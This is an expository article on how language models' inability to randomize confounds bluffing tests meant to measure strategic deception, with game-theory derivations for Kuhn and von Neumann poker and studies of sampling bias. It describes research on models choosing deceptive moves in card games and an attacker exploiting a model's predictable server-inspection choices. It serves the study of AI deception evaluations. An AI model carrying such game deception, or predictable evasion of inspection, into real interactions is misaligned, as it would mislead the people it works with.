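# Failures to randomize as a confound in bluffing tests of language models

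## Bluffing tests and the problem of random choice

A bluffing test has a language model play a game with hidden information and records how often and how successfully the model misrepresents its position. A bluff is a bet or claim that suggests a stronger hidden position than the player holds. Researchers and AI companies use these tests to study strategic deception.

Bluffing well depends partly on how often a player bluffs. Opponents soon learn to call a player who bluffs with every weak hand, and to fold against one who bets only with strong hands. Good players therefore use a mixed strategy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions available in a given situation. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on training a language model to play poker, gives the example of a player who raises with a certain hand 70% of the time and calls with it the other 30%. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models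 Mix?*, found that none of six language models reliably followed the probabilities in their instructions without an outside source of random numbers. A low or high bluffing score may therefore reflect poor randomizing rather than skill at deception.

Kuhn poker is a miniature game that researchers often use. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. A player may then check or bet another chip, and a player who faces a bet must call or fold. The jack cannot win a showdown, so a bet with the jack is always a bluff. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, had a small open-weight model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, play this game against itself in eight languages. In English, when it could check or bet, it bet 1.3% of the time with the jack and 92.2% of the time with the king. Averaged over the languages, the rates were 1.7%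 and 95.5%. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, a player bets the jack a third as often as the king, according to the strategy table in *AlphaExploitem* (2026). Cheng and colleagues call Gemma's near-absence of bluffs "conservative rather than necessarily optimal".

A model that rarely bluffs may not understand bluffing, and may simply bet good cards and check bad ones. It may also know the equilibrium strategy but fail to randomize. If it calculates that it should bet the jack one time in three, checking is the more likely action whenever it holds a jack. A model that always takes the more likely action will check every jack and bet every king, so its record with those two cards will look almost the same as Gemma's. Gemma's bluffing rate alone fits both explanations, but its play with the queen helps distinguish them. Gemma bet the queen 42.9% of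 the time in English, whereas equilibrium play never bets it, so a failure to randomize a correct strategy cannot explain the whole record. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that most top models handled poker well but "struggled with bluffing", which also fits both explanations.

### Why researchers use bluffing games

Deception is hard to identify in ordinary conversation because an observer seldom knows what the speaker had reason to believe. In a card game, the experimenter can see every card. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses a game in which a player lays cards face down and announces their rank. Software labels the move deceptive when the announcement does not match the cards, so no human judge has to guess at intentions. The prompts never ask for a lie, but the rules make lying useful and leave the choice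 to the model.

The payoff is also explicit. A player gains or loses chips, coins or cards, so the experimenter knows what a successful bluff was worth. Imran had models play the bluffing card game Coup, partly because it lets players decide whether to lie, whereas a game such as Mafia assigns some players a role that requires lying. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, wrote that Google DeepMind had added the social deduction game Werewolf to a public benchmark because it allows tests of a model's capacity for deception "without the stakes of real-world deployment". Kelly made that argument only for Werewolf. Poker joined the benchmark at the same time because it involves calculated risk under imperfect information, so a poker result needs further argument before it counts as evidence about deception.

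A computer can work out what good play is in small betting and claiming games, whereas nobody can compute how often a salesman ought to exaggerate. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, say they use games because every decision can be compared with a reference while the uncertainty remains real. Their reference strategies are close to equilibrium, with a remaining weakness of at most 0.013% of the largest payoff in each game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also computes an equilibrium, for a game of claims and challenges. A challenger in that game earns 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation, so challenging breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff. At equilibrium, claims open to challenge are bluffs at that rate.

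The difficulty comes in with the same advantage. At many decisions the computed standard is a probability, while the model returns one action.

### What a bluffing score mixes together

A confound is a factor other than the one under study that also affects the result, so an observer cannot tell from the result which factor caused it. When a researcher uses the frequency of bluffs to measure strategic deception, the model's ability to randomize is a confound. This is easiest to see by comparing that ability with two other factors that affect how often a model bluffs.

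Bluffing well requires three things. The first is understanding when to bluff. In Kuhn poker, this includes knowing that the jack is the card to bluff with and that the queen is a poor card to bet, since an opponent with the jack will fold and an opponent with the king will call. The second is willingness. A model may work out that a false claim would be to its advantage and still not make it, for instance because its training discourages misrepresentation. Tests that leave lying optional, such as those of Merrill and Srivastava and Imran, show what models do unprompted, but unwillingness to lie can lower the scores. The third is the ability to bluff at a chosen rate, which a player can lack even with the other two.

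Three models could score zero on a bluffing test by never betting the jack, each for a different reason. Model A treats betting as something to do only with good cards. Model B can work out that a bluff would increase its expected winnings, but avoids misrepresenting its hand. Model C aims to bluff one time in three but fails to randomize, so it checks every time. If each were given a die and told how to use it, C would immediately become a competent bluffer, while A would still have no bluffing strategy to apply it to. B might start bluffing if the prompt made clear that bluffing is an accepted part of the game. Anyone who takes the zero as reassurance about deception is assuming that it came from a model like B, or at least like A.

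The confound can also raise a score. If a good strategy bluffs 60% of the time, a model that always picks the more likely action will bluff every time and appear recklessly deceptive. It can even produce a respectable score by accident. Suppose the harness (the test software that prompts the model and applies its answers to the game) lists "bet" first in half of the prompts and "check" first in the other half. A model that always picks the first option will then bluff with half of its weak hands without considering whether to bluff.

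### How a language model makes a choice

It may seem odd that a language model should have trouble with randomness, since it generates text by a random process. The unit of that process is the token, a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities. In the notation of *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on methods of generating text, the numbers (called logits) form a vector z, and the probability of token i is

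p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. T is the temperature, which controls how spread out the sampling is. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. By convention, a temperature of 0 means the software always takes the most likely token.

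Suppose a model must reply with only an action, as in the three-player Kuhn poker prompt that *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reproduces. Assume for simplicity that "bet" and "check" are the only possible replies, that each is a single token, and that at temperature 1 the model bets with probability one third, or odds of 1 to 2. Changing the temperature to T raises these odds to the power 1/T, so the model bets 20% of the time at temperature 0.5 (odds of 1 to 4), about 41% at temperature 2, and never at temperature 0. Neither the model nor, in any ordinary sense, its understanding of the hand has changed. Raising the temperature further only brings the rate closer to one half, which is seldom the right rate for the game.

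Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before they draw. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Cheng and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.95. With that setting, if "check" has a probability of 96% when the model chooses its action, the sampler keeps only that token, and a bluff that should occur in 4% of hands never occurs. Foster switched off both kinds of truncation for the open-weight models to keep the full distribution. Kingston and colleagues ran their main games at temperature 0, where a model repeats its most likely reply whenever it gets an identical prompt. They therefore describe the variation in a model's actions as a joint product of the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.

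Many current models do not answer at once. They first write out their reasoning, often at length, and then give the action. The chance of a bet is then a sum over all the pieces of reasoning r that the model might have written:

P(bet) = Σ_r P(r) × P(bet | r)

The randomness comes mostly from the first factor, the choice of one line of reasoning over another. By the time the model reaches the answer, the second factor may be close to 0 or 1. After a paragraph that ends "the jack is too weak, so I will check", the probability of "check" might be 99.9%. Doubling the temperature for that one token would raise the chance of a bet only from 0.1% to about 3%. In such a case, the share of reasoning texts that end in favour of a bet determines the bluffing rate. If 98 out of 100 end with a check, the model bluffs 2% of the time, even if all 100 include the correct statement that the jack should bet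 one time in three. A higher temperature will vary the wording of the reasoning, but different wordings can easily lead to the same conclusion.

Researchers can interrupt a model's reasoning to see when it settles on an answer. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) treats the final answer as a probability distribution that depends on the reasoning so far, and estimates it by fixing the text up to some point and sampling many continuations. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the first position, before any answer is visible, at which the model prefers its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and does not switch afterwards. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and forced an answer. Commitment usually happened in a single sentence, on average around the middle of the text. Their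 problems came from mathematics, logic and science, where one answer is right, but a poker decision with two acceptable actions could well stay open for longer.

Merrill and Srivastava studied a closer case, since one of their five settings is the card game with false announcements. They drew 50 continuations from each point they examined and looked for sentences at which the chance of a deceptive move jumped by more than 30 percentage points. Some of the deceptive runs contained such a sentence well before the move, but many did not. They also kept only situations in which the same model had produced both an honest and a deceptive run. So a model's play can still vary when it reasons in writing, but the variation depends on which arguments the model happens to write down, and nothing in the sampling procedure ties the frequency of those arguments to the rate of bluffing that the game requires.

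### Selection and implementation

Foster divides playing a mixed strategy into two steps, selection and implementation. In a coin-guessing game, for example, one player secretly lays a coin heads or tails up, and the other wins it by guessing correctly. The hider's safe strategy is to show heads half of the time. Selection is deciding on that probability, and implementation is making choices that follow it and that the guesser cannot predict.

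A hider who decides on 70% heads and follows a well-made random device has made an error of selection, while one who decides on 50% and shows heads every time has made an error of implementation. The choices must also be serially independent, meaning that earlier choices give no information about the next one. A hider who strictly alternates between heads and tails has the rate exactly right but will lose every coin once the guesser notices the pattern. A harness that opens a new conversation for every round prevents deliberate alternation, since the model no longer sees its earlier choices, but it does not help with a model that reasons its way to heads each time.

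*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowing–doing gap" for cases where a model's action departs from its own reasoning. In one case, a small model wrote that a three and a ten made a weak hand and that folding was best, and then raised. Any reader of the transcript can see that error, but a failure to randomize is harder to catch in a single hand because a mixed strategy allows either action. It usually shows only in how often the model takes each action over many hands, though the model's reasoning sometimes reveals it. In a game much like the one with the coins, a larger Gemma model observed that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose.

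Foster recommends that anyone who delegates such decisions to a model assess the two steps separately. For the small Gemma model in Kuhn poker, this would require knowing what bluffing rate it had chosen for the jack, which a table of bets and checks does not show. Asking the model would help only partly, because "one third" is a standard answer in writing about the game, and a model could repeat it even if the figure had no effect on how it plays.

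## What game theory requires of a bluffer

How often a player should bluff depends on the rules of the game, the size of the bet and how often the player holds a strong hand. In a small enough game, finding the answer takes only school algebra. In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson solve a game with a single bet, which resembles the last round of a two-player poker hand.

### A game with one bet

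Suppose the pot holds one chip and the only possible bet is one chip. The bettor is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the other player (the caller) cannot tell which. If the bettor checks, the better hand wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the better hand wins all three chips. The chip in the pot at the start belongs to neither player, so a caller who folds earns 0.

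The bettor should always bet the unbeatable hand, because checking earns 1 and betting earns 1 or 2. That leaves the worthless hand. Let b be the probability that the bettor bluffs with it, and c the probability that the caller calls a bet. The unbeatable hand earns 1 + c on average. A bluff earns 1 when the caller folds and loses 1 when the caller calls, for an average of 1 − 2c, and a check with the worthless hand earns 0. The bettor's average earnings per hand are therefore

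E = ½(1 + c) + ½b(1 − 2c)

The caller gains 2 chips by calling a bluff and loses 1 by calling an unbeatable hand, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. In 100 deals, the bettor will hold about 50 unbeatable hands and bet them all. To reach the break-even proportion, the bettor should also bet 25 of the 50 worthless hands. If the bettor bluffs more than that, the caller should call every bet, and if the bettor bluffs less, the caller should always fold. Bluffs make a profit against someone who calls less than half the time, so the bettor should then bluff with every worthless hand. If the caller calls more than half the time, bluffs lose money and the bettor should stop. For neither player to gain by changing strategy, the bettor must bluff with half the worthless hands and the caller must call half the bets. The bettor then earns an average of 0.75 chips per deal.

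Ferguson and Ferguson derive these rates from the Indifference Principle, which says that if the opponent's optimal strategy mixes several actions, a player should make the opponent do equally well with any of them. The caller's payoffs thus determine how often the bettor bluffs, and the bettor's payoffs determine how often the caller calls. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) describes the same relationship from the mixing player's side. If a player uses two actions in equilibrium, both must be worth the same to that player, who would otherwise shift towards the better one.

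Against a caller at equilibrium, a bluff and a check with the worthless hand both earn 0, so a player who correctly calculates the best action finds a tie. The reason to bluff at one particular rate comes from the other hands the bettor might have held. Wang and colleagues therefore describe mixing as a way to control how much a bet reveals, and reject the view that it is noise around some underlying best decision.

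Programs that learn the value of each action may have the same difficulty. In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained two programs against each other in a simplified poker game. One used an algorithm designed to approach equilibrium, and the other learned an estimated value for each action. The second program attempted fewer bluffs, and the researchers suggest that it bluffed only when it estimated that bluffing would be profitable. This fits the theory, but neither program had settled into a stable strategy by the end of training, so other explanations are possible.

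One half is the right rate only for these particular stakes. For a pot of 1, a bet of size s and a probability w of holding the unbeatable hand, the solution of Ferguson and Ferguson becomes

b = s/(1 + s) × w/(1 − w)  and  c = 1/(1 + s)

If strong and worthless hands are still equally likely, the bettor should bluff with one worthless hand in three when betting half the pot, and two in three when betting twice the pot. A player who understands this but always takes the more likely action will never bluff at the smaller size and always bluff at the larger one. The rate also falls when strong hands are rarer. With a pot-sized bet and an unbeatable hand only a quarter of the time, the bettor should bluff with one worthless hand in six. If the bettor holds the unbeatable hand at least two thirds of the time, the formula gives a rate of 1 or more, so the bettor should always bluff, the caller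 should always fold, and neither needs to randomize.

Games with several rounds of betting require less convenient fractions. Ferguson and Ferguson work through a hand with $20 in the pot, three rounds of pot-sized bets ($20, $60 and $180) and a one-in-four chance that the bettor holds the winning card. With a losing card, the bettor should bet with probability 19/24 in the first round, 10/19 in the second and 2/5 in the third. The caller should call half the time in every round.

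### The cost of a wrong rate

A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given, known strategy. A caller who knows b and plays the best response folds to every bet when b is below one half and calls every bet when b is above it. Putting c = 0 and c = 1 into the formula for E gives the bettor's earnings:

E = 0.5 + 0.5b when b ≤ ½  
E = 1 − 0.5b when b ≥ ½

Earnings peak at 0.75 chips per hand when b is one half and fall to 0.5 when b is 0 or 1. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller folds every time and the strong hands win only the original chip. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller calls every time, and the bluffs lose as much as the strong hands gain from the extra calls. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, relative to equilibrium, against an opponent's best response. In this game it equals half the distance between b and one half. A bettor who bluffs 40% of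 the time can lose at most 0.05 chips per hand, while one who never bluffs can lose 0.25.

These losses occur only if the caller adapts. When c is one half, the b term disappears from the formula, and the bettor earns 0.75 at any bluffing rate. A player who never bluffs, a player who always bluffs and an expert all win the same amount on average from a caller who stays at equilibrium.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error on this basis. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent, such as checking the unbeatable hand, which earns 1 when a bet would earn 1.5. A frequency mistake is taking an action from the equilibrium mix at the wrong rate, which loses no money until an opponent adapts. In their example, rock-paper-scissors, every strategy breaks even against someone who picks each shape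 a third of the time at random, including always picking rock, so the game has no expected-value mistakes. Provost and colleagues note that their poker benchmark, which uses a fixed near-equilibrium opponent, measures only expected-value mistakes.

In some games, however, never bluffing is more than a mistake in frequency. At equilibrium in these games, players bluff every time with certain hands because bluffing is strictly better with those hands, and a player who never bluffs loses money against any competent opponent. Von Neumann's poker, discussed below, is one such game.

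### The right rate in a predictable order

Suppose the bettor bluffs with every second worthless hand, for a bluffing rate of exactly one half. Assume also that both players show their hands after each deal, so the caller can track the pattern.

Once the caller has found the alternating pattern, they know before each deal what the bettor will do with a worthless hand. If the next worthless hand is due for a bluff, then b = 1 for that deal and the caller should call any bet. If it is due for a check, then b = 0 and the caller should fold to any bet. The formula gives the bettor 0.5 in both cases, so alternating earns no more than never bluffing. The caller also no longer needs to be shown every hand, because they call, and so see the hand, whenever a bet could be a bluff, and fold only when a bet must mean a strong hand.

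Weaker patterns reduce the bettor's payoff by less. Suppose a bettor bluffs with probability 0.3 after bluffing with the previous worthless hand, and with probability 0.7 after checking it. The long-run rate is still one half, but a caller who remembers what the bettor did with the last worthless hand knows which probability applies and can hold the bettor's average payoff to 0.65 in both cases. Equilibrium play in a repeated game therefore requires each decision to bluff to be independent of earlier ones, as well as the right overall rate.

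The table gives the bettor's average earnings per hand. In the last column, the caller knows the bettor's strategy, including any pattern in it, and plays the best response.

| Play with worthless hands | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls | Caller knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Bluffs half, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
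| Bluffs every second one | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the last column separates random bluffing from alternation. A count of bluffs would give the two the same score.

Bet sizes can also reveal a player's hand. Ferguson and Ferguson report a result by Cutler that the bettor may as well always bet the maximum in the one-bet game where any size up to that maximum is allowed. They warn that letting the size depend on the hand is dangerous. A player could bluff at the right rate and in an unpredictable order and still lose by making smaller bets when bluffing.

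### Kuhn poker

In the one-bet game, only one player has private information. In Kuhn poker, which uses a jack, a queen and a king, each player has a hidden card. If the first player checks, the second may check or bet. A check leads to a showdown, and after a bet the first player calls or folds.

Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, begins by removing choices that cannot help. Nobody should call with the jack or fold the king, and neither player has anything to gain by betting the queen. Five probabilities remain. The first player bets the jack with probability a, bets the king with probability k, and, after checking the queen and facing a bet, calls with probability q. The second player bets the jack after a check with probability x, and calls a bet with the queen with probability y. Adding up the six possible deals gives the first player's average winnings per hand:

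E = [a − q + x(3q − 1 − k) + y(k − 3a)] / 6

The first player can make the second player's choices irrelevant by setting both brackets to zero, which requires k = 3a and q = a + 1/3. The first player's winnings are then −1/18 whatever x and y are. The rate a can be anything from 0 to 1/3, so the first player has a family of equilibrium strategies. The second player's only equilibrium strategy is to set x and y to 1/3. Every term containing a, k or q then cancels, and the first player again loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributes this disadvantage to having to take the initiative.

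The first player can therefore play perfectly without ever bluffing. At a = 0, the player always opens with a check, calls a later bet one time in three with the queen, and always calls with the king. A first player who never bets the jack but bets every king is exploitable, because the second player can fold the queen to every bet. Even with the best choice of q, this first player loses 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice the equilibrium loss. Both strategies have a bluffing rate of zero, so an observer has to look at how each plays the king to tell them apart.

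The second player has no such freedom and must bluff with the jack a third of the time after a check. A second player who never does so, but otherwise plays correctly, loses 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of winning 1/18 against a best-responding opponent, who bets every king and folds every queen to a bet. If the second player always bluffs, the opponent checks the king, calls with every queen and wins 1/6 of a chip per hand. Relative to correct play, always bluffing therefore loses twice as much as never bluffing, whereas in the one-bet game the two lose the same amount. Never bluffing can be correct for the first player but is always wrong for the second, so a test that averages a model's bluffing rate over both seats mixes two different cases.

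A first player who bets the queen does a sixth of a chip worse on average than one who checks it, even if the second player always plays the equilibrium strategy. Some of Gemma's queen bets would therefore have lost it chips against any sound opponent, while its failure to bluff would have lost it nothing until the opponent adapted.

Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. When the bet is larger than the ante (the chip each player puts in at the start) but less than twice as large, the first player's only equilibrium strategy never bluffs, but the second player must still bluff sometimes. When the bet is exactly twice the ante, the game has an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs. Raising the bet in Kuhn poker from one chip to two would therefore make never bluffing perfect play instead of a weakness.

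### Hidden cards in place of dice

A player who needs to bluff with half of the worthless hands can sometimes do so without choosing at random. Suppose the worthless hands in the one-bet game are equally likely to be red or black, and colour does not affect which hand wins. The bettor can bluff with every red one and check every black one. The caller still faces a bluff in one bet out of three, and knowing the rule does not help because the caller cannot see the colour of the current hand. Shuffling between hands also makes the bluffs serially independent.

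Poker players have long used this method. An article on Poker1 recommends picking one suit and making the less usual play only when the first card is of that suit, which gives odds of 3 to 1. Using two suits gives even odds, and combining both starting cards in Texas hold'em allows finer divisions. The article suggests changing the suit from time to time as a precaution. This has a small theoretical justification, because an opponent's cards carry some information about the player's suits. If no other cards are visible, the chance that the player's first card is a heart is 11 in 50 when the opponent holds two hearts and 13 in 50 when the opponent holds none.

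Randomness can also come from outside the cards. Another Poker1 article repeats a suggestion by the poker writer David Sklansky that players base their decisions on the position of their watch's second hand. According to the article, players probably can't make their decisions truly random by effort alone.

The caller can use hidden cards in the same way. Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a hand of five-card stud in which the bettor shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8 and needs a 4 or a 9 as the hidden card to win. With a pot-sized bet, the bettor should bluff 4 times in 35. A caller whose own hidden card is a 4 or a 9 should always call, because that card makes the bettor's straight less likely. With any other hidden card, the caller should fold 43 times in 70. Overall, the caller then folds to a bluff exactly half the time. The hidden card supplies part of the randomness the caller needs.

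With enough different hands, a player may need no extra randomness. In von Neumann's model of poker, each player puts in one unit and is dealt a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The higher number wins a showdown. The first player either checks, which leads straight to a showdown, or bets, in which case the second player calls or folds. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* gives the solution for a pot-sized bet of 2 units. The first player bets with any hand above 7/9 and bluffs with any hand below 1/9, and the second player calls with any hand above 5/9. The first player therefore makes one bluff for every two bets with strong hands, the same proportion as in the one-bet game.

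A player should bluff with the worst hands because middling hands gain more from checking. The strength of a weak hand makes little difference when a bluff is called, but it matters a great deal when the player checks. With the middling hand 0.5, a check wins the 2-unit pot half the time and earns 1 on average, while a bluff earns only 2/9. With the hand 0, a check earns nothing and a bluff still earns 2/9. A player who made the right number of bluffs but made them with middling hands would earn much less, and a better source of random numbers would not correct that choice of hands.

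The same figures show that never bluffing can be an expected-value mistake. Almost every hand below 1/9 does strictly better by bluffing than by checking, so a first player who checks them all earns less than they could, even against a caller who never adapts. The loss is small, about 1/81 of a unit per deal, compared with the 1/9 of a unit that the first player wins at equilibrium.

An earlier model by Borel differs only in that a player who does not bet must fold. With a bet of 2, the first player should bet every hand above 1/2 and bluff with half of the hands below it. It is optimal either to toss a coin for each weak hand or to choose a fixed set of hands in advance. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend bluffing with the hands between 1/4 and 1/2, which can do slightly better than tossing a coin because these hands sometimes win when an opponent calls too loosely.

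This convenience does not extend to every form of poker. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that von Neumann's equilibrium no longer exists if the first player can choose among many bet sizes instead of one. Norman offers a solution in which a player with a weak hand bluffs at random. This solution is a sequential equilibrium, a stricter kind of equilibrium that also requires sensible play in situations the players do not expect to reach.

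Kuhn poker is at the other extreme, with a single jack that has no suit and nothing else to vary, so every hand with the jack looks the same to the player holding it. A second player who always responds the same way when holding the jack after a check will bluff either every time or never. In a game with a full deck, a player might respond in a fixed way to each exact combination of cards and still bluff at the right overall rate. A model that always gives the same answer when it is given the same hand has therefore failed to mix in Kuhn poker, but that behaviour alone doesn't prove a failure in Texas hold'em.

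Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, extended the idea from hidden cards to hidden preferences. His argument, known as purification, addresses the problem that a player who is indifferent between two actions has no reason to keep to any particular rate. Suppose that on each deal of the one-bet game the bettor feels a slight liking or distaste for bluffing, worth no more than a hundredth of a chip, and the caller feels something similar about calling. Neither can observe the other's feeling. If the caller calls half the time, bluffing and checking are worth the same in chips, so the bettor follows the feeling. When likes and dislikes are equally common, the bettor bluffs with half of the worthless hands and strictly prefers the chosen action on each one. The caller's feelings produce the right calling rate in the same way. If likes and dislikes are not equally common,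 the rates shift a little, but the shift disappears as the feelings become weaker.

Such players appear to choose at random, though neither does. The argument still requires a private influence on their choices that varies from one deal to the next. A language model that receives the same prompt each time and whose only objective is to win chips has no obvious influence of this kind, apart from chance differences in its written reasoning.

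### Leaving equilibrium against a weak opponent

Equilibrium play protects a player who knows nothing about the opponent. In the one-bet game, a bettor who bluffs with half of their worthless hands earns 0.75 whatever the caller does, and so gains nothing from the caller's mistakes. If the caller calls only 30% of bets, the bettor does best by bluffing with every worthless hand, which earns 0.85. If the caller calls 80% of bets, the bettor does best by never bluffing, which earns 0.90, while always bluffing earns 0.60.

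Caro gives players much the same advice in *Mike Caro poker word is Random*. He thinks break-even bluffing is seldom a good solution in practice, because no opponent plays perfectly. He recommends bluffing when an opponent is unlikely to call often enough, and never bluffing when the opponent is likely to call too often. He also says players should not randomize when other factors point to a clear choice.

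The program in *AlphaExploitem* shows how much a player can gain from such adjustments. It reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent and trained partly against a set of deliberately weak players. In Kuhn poker it won about 0.38 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand from those players. A comparison program, trained only against versions of itself and without the record, won about 0.03. When the researchers hid the record from the trained program, its winnings fell by roughly half. Against weak players it had not met in training, its average winnings in Kuhn poker hardly rose during training, although it captured a growing share of what a best response would have won. All the hand-made opponents followed fixed strategies, so they never tried to exploit the program's own departures from equilibrium.

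If the caller who called 30% of bets notices the constant bluffing and starts to call every time, the bettor's earnings drop from 0.85 to 0.50. A skilled player therefore needs evidence about the opponent before departing from the equilibrium strategy, and has to watch for changes in how the opponent plays. A model that stops bluffing after an opponent has called ten bets in a row may be responding well to what it has seen. The opponent's calls cannot be the reason if the model never bluffs from the first hand onwards, or if the harness doesn't show it the earlier hands.

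## Tests of following stated probabilities

Researchers can test implementation on its own by putting the probabilities in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to choose a rate. If the prompt asks for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, and the model answers tails in all of 100 separate conversations, the failure must be in implementation. Such tests need no opponent or cards, and scoring them takes little more than counting the answers.

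Early tests used coin flips. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several models to flip a coin, at least 100 times per model, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, answered heads in all 660 flips at temperatures up to 1 and gave a few tails only at 1.5. OpenAI's ChatGPT models varied their answers more but also refused more often. People also favor heads when they invent coin flips, starting over 80% of their sequences with it, but they still produce plenty of tails. Later researchers also tested unequal probabilities, which matter more for bluffing because few bluffing rates are exactly one half.

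### Collapse onto the likelier answer

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a range of target distributions, with 200 separate calls per target at temperature 1. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model answered A every time. With three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, it chose the first 98% of the time. Another target assigned 50% each to the numbers 1 and 5, and zero to 2, 3 and 4. The model correctly avoided 2, 3 and 4, but it also never answered 5.

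The percentages did affect the answer, since the model switched from A to B when the researchers gave the 70% to B. It treated a mixed strategy as an instruction to choose the action with the higher probability.

Changing the sampling settings could not have fixed this. At temperature T, two options whose logits differ by g have odds of e^(g/T) to 1, so odds of 70 to 30 require g/T to be about 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 between the top two options. A gap of 14 would require a temperature near 17, but the interface to the model allows at most 2. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature as far as 10 in similar tests. The answers came closer to the target at high temperatures but still failed a statistical test of fit, and the models often broke the required answer format.

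Gu and colleagues also calculated how well a hypothetical attacker could exploit such a bias. They had Google's Gemini models choose one of four servers to inspect, and told them to use equal probabilities so that an attacker could not exploit the choice. An attacker who knows the inspection rates will hit the server that the model inspects least. A defender does best by inspecting all four equally often, which limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini-3.1 Pro inspected server C about 70% of the time and server B in nearly all the other calls, so the attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time. The attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini-3 Flash. The same best-response calculation gives a bluffer's exploitability.

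Giving the model a procedure doesn't help much either. To answer A 70% of the time, it could think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer A if the number is 70 or less. But when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number in that range, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they banned 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls. If the model picks its number as it did when 42 was allowed and follows the procedure correctly, it will answer A in at least 78% of calls.

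### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one answer at a time, such as giving examples in the prompt, warning it about the bias and asking it to reason step by step. They measured the error as total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and, for two options, is the gap between the requested and actual rates. Averaged over five targets, the error was at least 0.43 with every method. When they instead asked for the whole distribution in one reply, either as probabilities or as a list of sample answers, the error dropped to 0.03.

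That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the prompt had already stated the distribution and the model could copy it. A second experiment avoids this problem by using 100 opinion-survey questions without giving the model the American public's actual answers, which the researchers knew. In the standard method, the model plays 100 different respondents, one per call, and the researchers add up the answers. This gave an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for a single request for the overall distribution. The model's estimate of public opinion was much better than its simulated sample, though still not very accurate.

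The sample went wrong because repeated calls often gave the same answer. When the researchers put the same question to the same imaginary respondent 50 times, they got the same answer every time in 57% of cases.

### Dependence on labels and order

A model can favour a particular word or list position, and a single average may hide this. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose uniformly from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favoured "up". When the list was reordered to "up, down, left, right, fire", they favoured "left" and "right". The preference seems to be partly for the middle of the list. Gemini models also tended to make C the correct answer when they wrote four-option multiple-choice questions.

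Shuffling the options can make such a preference look random. Jang and colleagues used this effect deliberately, varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls, which cut the error on the survey questions by 21%. They attribute the gain to each call producing a different fixed answer, so the variation came from the harness rather than the model.

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 50 paraphrases of a prompt with the options in random order. This worked well for equal probabilities but less well for unequal ones. Shuffling gives each action the same chance of appearing in the position the model favours, but it cannot make the model choose one action a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time. A model might therefore appear to randomize competently in a coin-guessing game but fail when it has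 to bluff a third of the time.

### Predictable sequences

Gu and colleagues also asked Gemini-2.5-Pro for random digits from 0 to 9 with all its previous answers listed in the prompt. Each digit came up about equally often, unlike in separate conversations. But the model tended to move away from digits it had just given, so each answer was negatively correlated with the next several. When the prompt showed only the last answer, the correlation was much stronger and changed sign at every step, so high and low digits tended to alternate.

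Foster found the same pattern in a choice between two actions. Five of six models came within about five points of an equal split, but they switched actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, while independent choices would switch half of the time. An opponent could often predict such a model's next action from its last one, as with a bettor who bluffs with every second worthless hand.

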